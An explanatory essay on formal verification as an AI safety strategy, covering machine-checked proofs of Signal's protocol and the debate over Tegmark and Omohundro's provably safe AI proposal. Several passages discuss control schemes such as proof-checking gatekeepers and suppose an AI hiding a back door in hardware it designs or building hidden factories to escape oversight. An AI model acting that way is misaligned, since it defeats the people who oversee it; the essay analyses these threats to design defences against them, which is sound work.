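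Cryspen, a company that verifies cryptographic software, had worked with Signal on its newest encryption code. According to Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, the proofs for this code covered only its core, and verification of the full codebase was "still some distance away". But Signal's engineers already had the proofs running automatically, so a code change that broke one would raise an error.

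*Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026) lays out the method. One group describes Signal's protocol and its possible attackers in Lean and proves that the design is secure. Another translates Signal's Rust code into Lean with a tool called Aeneas and proves that individual functions do what they should. The next stage connects the two, so that the security of the design carries over to the code. Later work covers how the app manages sessions and how the separate protocols behave together.

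One example is a function that handles numbers too large for a single unit of computer memory by storing each in five 64-bit pieces. The code is written for speed, and it is hard to tell whether it is correct by reading it. The specification takes a few lines. It requires the output to equal the input modulo a fixed number *p* (they may differ only by a multiple of *p*), and the output and each of its five pieces to stay below set limits. People write these specifications, and coding agents can write the proofs. Lean checks that the proofs are valid, and people check that they are readable enough to maintain. The project's software also lists every unproved gap and every assumption, with a reason for each.

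In April, the foundation was still asking volunteers to supply specifications and proofs for basic functions. In May, Tan reported weak first results on tasks taken from the same cryptographic library as the five-piece example.

The biggest advance came from outside the foundation. On 10 November 2026, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI agents at Google DeepMind had proved key security properties of libsignal, the standard implementation of Signal's protocol. The proofs cover the exchange that sets up a chat and the constant changing of keys afterwards. They establish, among other things, that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages and that a conversation can become secure again after a break-in. The work took four weeks, according to the Wired article quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier,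 2026).

The division of labour was close to what Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed. An agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, other agents searched for proofs on their own, and Lean's checker accepted only proofs of the approved specifications. Chaudhuri and colleagues also worked on the machine instructions instead of the source code, so nobody has to trust the compiler, which Ken Thompson had shown how to corrupt. When they tried older versions of Signal with known flaws, the system identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not be verified. This is good evidence that the specifications were strong enough to rule out at least some real mistakes.

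EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proofs cover a small program that uses libsignal for one-to-one chats, not the whole library. The anoni.net community's *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026) adds that they don't cover group chats, Signal's servers or key generation. Nobody needs to read the roughly 6.5 million lines of proof the agents wrote, but people do have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, nearly 90 times the length of Metamath's checker.

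## Would proofs make powerful AI safe, and are they the only way?

The Signal proofs guarantee a few well-understood properties of one program. Tegmark and Omohundro claimed much more when they subtitled their 2023 paper "the only path to controllable AGI". In the abstract, they call proof the only path that *guarantees* control, but in the section that argues for the claim, they say their approach is likely the only way to avoid existential risk (human extinction or something comparably bad). The claim about guaranteed control is close to true by definition, since a guarantee against every possible attack is more or less a proof, but the claim about existential risk needs an argument.

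### A proof or an attack

Tegmark and Omohundro start from Gödel's completeness theorem. A *model* of a set of axioms is anything that satisfies all of them. The theorem states that if a statement is true in every model, the axioms prove it. So if the axioms don't prove a statement, it is false in at least one model. Tegmark and Omohundro apply this to computers, since even the largest has a finite number of states. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. They add that a powerful AGI may find that way, and that a malicious one will use it.

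This argument depends on the machine being finite, because the model in which the statement fails need not be the real machine. A program with unlimited memory could search standard mathematics for a contradiction and launch a missile if it found one. If standard mathematics is consistent, the program never launches anything, so no attack exists. But by Gödel's *incompleteness* theorem, a consistent standard mathematics can't prove its own consistency, so its axioms can't prove the program safe either.

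If a machine has limited memory, either a proof that it is safe or an attack on it must exist. Someone could in principle list every state the machine can reach under every possible input. If no state on the list is dangerous, the list is a proof of safety. If one is, the inputs that lead to it are an attack.

The list can be very long, because a machine with *n* bits of memory has up to 2ⁿ states. With 300 bits, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Some proofs can be much shorter, like the one-line invariant for binary addition. But there is no guarantee that every safe machine has a short proof, and most complexity theorists believe that some don't. When a search finds no proof, the machine may be unsafe, the proof may be too long, or the search may not have been good enough.

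Attacks can be just as hard to find. Suppose a computer opens only for a secret 128-bit key. The safety property that nobody without the key can get in is false, because an attacker could guess the key. But an AGI making a trillion guesses a second would need, on average, about 400 million times the age of the universe to do so. Cryptographers therefore prove something weaker, usually that an attacker with limited computing power has only a tiny chance of success, assuming that some mathematical problem is as hard as it seems. Tegmark and Omohundro's list of open problems includes proofs that bad outcomes have "probabilities below specified limits". If small risks are acceptable, a system can be safe enough even if nobody has proved it.

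Omohundro later defended the more modest claim that if a system really does guarantee a property, a proof of that property exists. He said critics had the implication backwards and that he wasn't promising formal methods could guarantee any property people might want. He added that complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident. That is a good reason to design systems with proofs in mind, but it rests on engineering experience, not on Gödel's work.

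### Defining harm

A proof also needs a formal statement of what to prove. In October 2023 a commenter on the proposal gave the example of an AI that refuses to help terrorists spread a virus. The commenter argued that nobody knows how to define "virus" in terms of an AI's inputs and outputs, and that "terrorist" and "help" are harder still. Even "dog" is too hard, because the specification would be a formula that takes the roughly three million numbers in a 1024-by-1024 colour image and gives the probability that a particular person would say it shows a dog. The best anyone can do is train a network on pictures of dogs and treat what it learns as the definition, which means trusting the network.

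Omohundro replied that coarse rules would be enough to prevent extinction. Some would apply to all software, which shouldn't expose private information, use memory outside its own area or get stuck in an endless loop. Others would apply to machines such as planes and robots, which mustn't crash into things or hurt people.

The software rules are easy to state because they concern only the program itself, so a program can obey all of them and still design a virus. Another commenter, who strongly favours proof-carrying code, thought it was within reach to prove that a program does its job under attack, but proving that it will never damage anything else is much harder. A series of innocent-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database server, and a proof that ruled this out would need a description of every such server. Omohundro suggested starting with machine-checkable versions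 of existing safety rules. This is more promising, but those rules leave a lot to the judgement of the people who follow them, and a specification would have to spell out that judgement.

How hard it is to prove DNA synthesis safe depends on the rule chosen. In the 2023 scenario, an AI that designs biochemicals would produce only designs "provably safe for humans". Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, objected in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this would take about "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro answered that he and Tegmark had never meant a machine to work out which sequences are safe. They assumed that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, so the proof would only have to show that the synthesiser can't make anything else.

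That specification is far easier to write, but it leaves the hard question to the board. It also forbids every new sequence until the board approves it, which is a serious restriction on researchers whose job is to make new ones. In the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds set a good exercise: write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on making DNA synthesis secure.

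### Is this the machine in the proof?

Andrew Dickson made the most detailed case against the plan in August 2024. He argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the dangers are in the physical world. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the lander's software had no bugs that would make it fail. The guarantee did not cover a short circuit, a faulty transistor or the landing itself. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

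He doubts that proofs can cover the rest any time soon. To predict exactly how a new virus affects people, he says, researchers would have to simulate it in a whole human body over several years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a valid proof, the owner of a DNA synthesiser would have to know that their machine matches the one described in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and checking could mean taking it apart. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine it runs on at all.

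One commenter complained that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than anyone had made. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a May 2024 paper that Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote with a larger group, gave the example of synthesisers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens, and checking that doesn't require simulating a human body. The complaint is fair for that example, but less so for the 2023 paper, whose phrase "provably safe for humans" invites Dickson's reading. It also doesn't resolve the problem of securing the physical synthesiser, because a ban on particular pathogens is useless if a hidden circuit gets around it.

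Tegmark and Omohundro knew about this problem. They describe an attack in which someone adds a hidden capacitor to a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door. They list detecting such flaws as an open problem, along with making sensors reliable and avoiding errors when engineers describe a physical device as a computation. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a guide for developers, treats the match between the verified model and the real system as one of the main tests of a formal proof's quality as evidence.

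Critics and defenders of the proposal both cite an attack called Rowhammer. A proof based on a computer's circuit diagram might show that a program never writes to a particular memory cell. But if the program rapidly changes the cells on either side, it can change that cell's contents anyway. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligence now would kill everyone, use Rowhammer to show why a proof may not hold on a real machine. Omohundro sees it as a reason to write better proofs. With a model that includes the physics of the memory chip, an AI could identify the dangerous patterns of access and rewrite software to avoid them. This would probably work for Rowhammer now that people know about it, but before it was discovered, a proof that ignored it would have passed every check.

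Omohundro told Dickson that he agreed with most of the specific points but drew different conclusions. Physicists already have equations that cover everything in ordinary life, he argued, and people can prove things about a system without simulating it. He gave the example of a weight on a spring. If *m* is its mass, *x* its distance from the resting point, *v* its speed and *k* the stiffness of the spring, its acceleration *a* obeys *m·a = −k·x*. Its energy is:

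*E = ½·m·v² + ½·k·x²*

The energy changes at the rate *v·(m·a + k·x)*, which is always zero, so *E* stays constant. Since *½·m·v²* can't be negative, the weight can never move further than √(2*E*/*k*) from its resting point.

The proof covers all future time, but only because a spring has such a simple conserved quantity. Another commenter thought it highly unlikely that anything as simple exists for complex neural networks. The equation also leaves out the fact that a real spring loses energy and eventually breaks.

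His better answer is that engineers can choose what they build, so they need proofs only about machines designed to make proof easy. Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested a small test, a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. In an ordinary lock, the same parts sense the shape of the key and check whether it is right, and lockpickers exploit this. Omohundro would separate the two jobs, so that the part an attacker can reach holds no information about the correct key.

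Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody would produce a verified lock that experts couldn't pick. He wins if there is no verified design with at least three physical copies by the end of 2026. Otherwise, he loses if experts have tried and failed to pick the lock by the end of 2027. A co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* took the other side but later put the chance of meeting the deadline below 10%, because no relevant project had started. That estimate reflects how little anyone has tried more than whether such a lock is possible. Still, a lock is much simpler than a DNA synthesiser.

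### Gatekeepers

Hatfield-Dodds also argued that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools. Omohundro concedes this, saying that verifying transformers directly isn't likely to be practical, and he gave a simple example of why. Suppose *x* is between 0 and 1, and a tool has to work out the possible values of *x − x*. A basic method treats the two *x*'s as if they could differ, so it gives a range of −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. More careful methods avoid this particular mistake, but in a large network such errors can build up until the ranges are too wide to be useful.

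Omohundro puts a *gatekeeper* between the network and any dangerous equipment. The AI can compute anything, but before it can operate the equipment, it has to submit its plan with a proof that the plan obeys the safety rules. The gatekeeper checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. For a DNA synthesiser, the gatekeeper would check that the requested sequence is on the permitted list.

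The 2023 paper already included this idea, alongside the prediction that powerful deployed systems would generally not be neural networks. Gatekeepers make that prediction much less important, because an unverified network can keep running and nobody has to extract everything it has learned. This helps because extraction works poorly on large networks.

The gatekeeper still has to withstand a very capable AI. In StarTalk's *The Ethics of AI with Batya Friedman & Steve Omohundro*, Omohundro said that the laws of physics and mathematical proof are the only two things such an AI certainly can't subvert. He wants AI to help design the hardware that will constrain it. When the hosts compared this to a prisoner designing his own cell, Omohundro agreed that an AI with its own goals would try to hide a back door, and said this was why the design needs a proof.

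Gatekeepers protect only the equipment that has them. One critic said that a hostile AGI could build its own hidden factories, perhaps underground. Omohundro called this problem "potentially huge". His long-term designs require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the period before it exists to be the most dangerous. Such an infrastructure would give enormous power to whoever sets its rules. Omohundro discussed the paper and the risk of totalitarianism in the Future of Life Institute's *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (2023).

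Omohundro wrote that an AI that can't prove its plan safe "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". Another commenter replied that applying this rule to every potentially dangerous use would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive". The rule is reasonable for a DNA synthesiser, because refusing a request does little harm compared with a pandemic. It is much less convincing for a self-driving car. The proof would have to define a pedestrian, which is as hard as defining a dog, and a car without a proof might already be safer than a human driver.

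### From certainty to probability

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* restated the idea to allow for uncertainty. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof can be about a probability. For example, it might show that the risk of a DNA sequence being used for harm is below a set limit.

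This is more realistic than a promise that harm is impossible, but the result depends on how good the world model is. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of disaster is at most *ε* if the model is right, and let *δ* be the chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. Then all anyone can conclude is:

*chance of disaster ≤ ε + δ*

If *ε* is one in a billion and *δ* is 1%, the overall limit is about 1%, and a better proof won't lower it. Only experiments and experience with the real system can reduce *δ*. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro warned against relying on such evidence, because a clever opponent can manufacture it. Hatfield-Dodds, who declined an invitation to co-author the 2024 paper, thinks this approach mostly moves the problem into the world model. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

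The 2024 paper also softened the "only path" claim. It still held that AI needs quantitative guarantees, but said that its approach "may not be the only route to achieving such guarantees". The alternative it suggested, extracting a readable policy from a trained network, was already part of the 2023 plan.

### Doing without a guarantee

Yudkowsky and Soares fear superintelligence at least as much as Tegmark and Omohundro do, but they don't ask for a proof. They write in *If Anyone Builds It* that a proof of good behaviour is probably impossible even in principle, and that society is right to take justified risks. They want development to stop because they think building superintelligence with today's knowledge would probably end in disaster.

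Another option, therefore, is not to build the systems, at least for a while. Omohundro signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and says a pause would be great if it were possible. But he expects other countries to carry on, so he thinks a pause would only give people a little more time, which they should use to work on provable safety. A commenter replied that even a temporary or partial pause would be useful, because fewer people would be working on dangerous systems.

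Hatfield-Dodds wants to combine formal verification with experiments, other tests and whatever else works in practice. Tegmark and Omohundro had already argued that anyone who favours another approach must give "a detailed explanation of how they guarantee success". Their own plan doesn't yet meet that standard either, because it depends on sensors, tamper-proof hardware and safety rules that nobody can currently guarantee. Peter McCluskey, one of the proposal's more sympathetic reviewers, estimated in 2023 that the plan had about a 50% chance of significantly reducing the risk from AI if the whole world agreed to require it.
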